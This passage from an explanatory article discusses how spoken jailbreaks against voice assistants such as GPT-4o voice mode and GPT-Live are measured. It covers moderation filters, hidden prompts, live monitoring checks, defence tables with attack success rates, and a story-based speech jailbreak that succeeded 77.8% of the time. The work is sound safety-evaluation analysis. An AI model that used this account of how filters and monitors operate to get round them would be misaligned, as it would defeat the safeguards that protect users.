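In ChatGPT's GPT-4o voice mode, OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's answer, ran its text moderation model over the transcripts, and blocked the answer if it found certain kinds of harmful content. OpenAI also blocked prompts that contained erotic or violent language. A text-transferred attack keeps its original words, so the filter could catch it even if the voice model failed to refuse. Another classifier ended the conversation if the model drifted from its approved voice, and OpenAI says this caused unnecessary cut-offs, especially in languages other than English. An outside tester could easily mistake such a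 cut-off for a refusal.

Another difference is that a company can start every conversation with instructions that users never see. During the first limited release of the voice mode, for instance, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing.

The defence tests in JALMBench indicate how much such additions can matter. The table shows Peng and colleagues' average success rates for plain spoken requests and all eight attacks in the ICLR edition, including the four designed for audio.

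| Added defence | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 61.7% |
| LLaMA-Guard filter on replies | 21.2% | 27.2% |
| Azure filter on replies | 25.6% | 41.8% |
| AdaShield prompt | 19.7% | 20.7% |

Without an added defence, Gemini was much easier to attack than GPT-4o-Audio. When the AdaShield prompt was sent as text with the recording, the same two models were only one point apart. A ranking of models from API tests may therefore not hold for the products built on them, because product developers choose their own prompts and filters.

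Timing also matters in live conversations. The system may reply too early, as the ChatGPT app did with some jailbreaks, and the user may interrupt its answer. Tests that use finished recordings don't include either of these events.

The model behind an app can change while the app's name stays the same. GPT-Live passes harder questions to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and Willison quotes OpenAI's plan to keep updating that model as newer ones come out. A jailbreak success rate for GPT-Live describes a combination of models at a particular time. If the voice model passes a request on as text, this part of the system resembles a cascaded one, and the second model's text safety training applies.

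Different ChatGPT users may be talking to different voice models at the same time. Paying users get GPT-Live-1 by default, and others get GPT-Live-1 mini. According to the technology news site Thurrott (2026), the mobile app still uses the older turn-based voice models for conversations with video or screen sharing, so a tester who switches on the camera may be testing one of those.

Older app results are hard to compare with newer API results. The story-based attack that Shen and colleagues wrote for speech succeeded 77.8% of the time in the ChatGPT app in May 2024. When Chen and colleagues tried it on the June 2025 version of GPT-4o-audio, only 26% of replies lacked a refusal phrase, and the mean StrongREJECT score was 0.06. OpenAI may have trained the model against the attack in the meantime, but the drop can't be attributed to better training alone, because the requests were different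 and the app was almost certainly transcribing speech in 2024.

### What OpenAI has published about GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the new voice models with the ones they replaced. It gives no scores for the same prompts in written form, so readers cannot use it to calculate a modality gap for GPT-Live.

OpenAI ran two new sets of tests. The first uses real recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, after steps to remove personal information. This partly addresses OpenAI's earlier concern that synthetic speech is unrepresentative. However, OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated a response and judged the response for safety. It is unclear whether GPT-Live received the recording or the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test would show little about how it handles sound.

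For the second set, OpenAI wrote prompts about difficult cases under its safety policies and converted them to speech. OpenAI states clearly that the models received audio for this set.

GPT-Live did as well as or better than the older models on all the synthetic prompts and most of the real ones. The exceptions were GPT-Live-1's score for handling emotional reliance, which was 0.82 compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, and the mini version's score for sexual content, which was 0.95 compared with 0.97. OpenAI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

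The comparison with real recordings favours the new models, because OpenAI built it around cases in which the older ones had not responded ideally. If two equally safe models make mistakes on different prompts, testing both on the prompts that the first got wrong will make the second look better. The advantage may be modest, since the older models scored 0.88 and 0.97 and so passed most of the prompts in those two categories. OpenAI warns that the prompts are deliberately difficult and that the scores don't measure how often the models give unsafe answers in everyday use.

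OpenAI also warns against relying on synthetic prompts alone. Good results on them show that safety training works for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. The same warning applies to most academic studies of spoken jailbreaks, because they use a single synthetic recording per attempt.

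In the finished product, automatic checks monitor the conversation as it happens. They can steer or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI says it designed these safeguards to match those for its text models. If a jailbreak takes three minutes to read aloud, the checks can act at any point during the reading, but they may not be able to do this in an API test that submits a finished recording.

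Internal and external testers also attacked the voice models with all these system-level safeguards switched off. Their attacks included distorted audio and voices that sounded like children. They first tested a version without safety training, then ran two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-Live's resistance to spoken attacks comes from the model and how much from the checks around it.

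Researchers can now test GPT-Live-1 outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced on 10 September that developers could use the model in their own products, two months after it reached the ChatGPT app. The API version gives developers more control over how the model speaks and acts, so researchers who test it will need to report their instructions along with the success rates.
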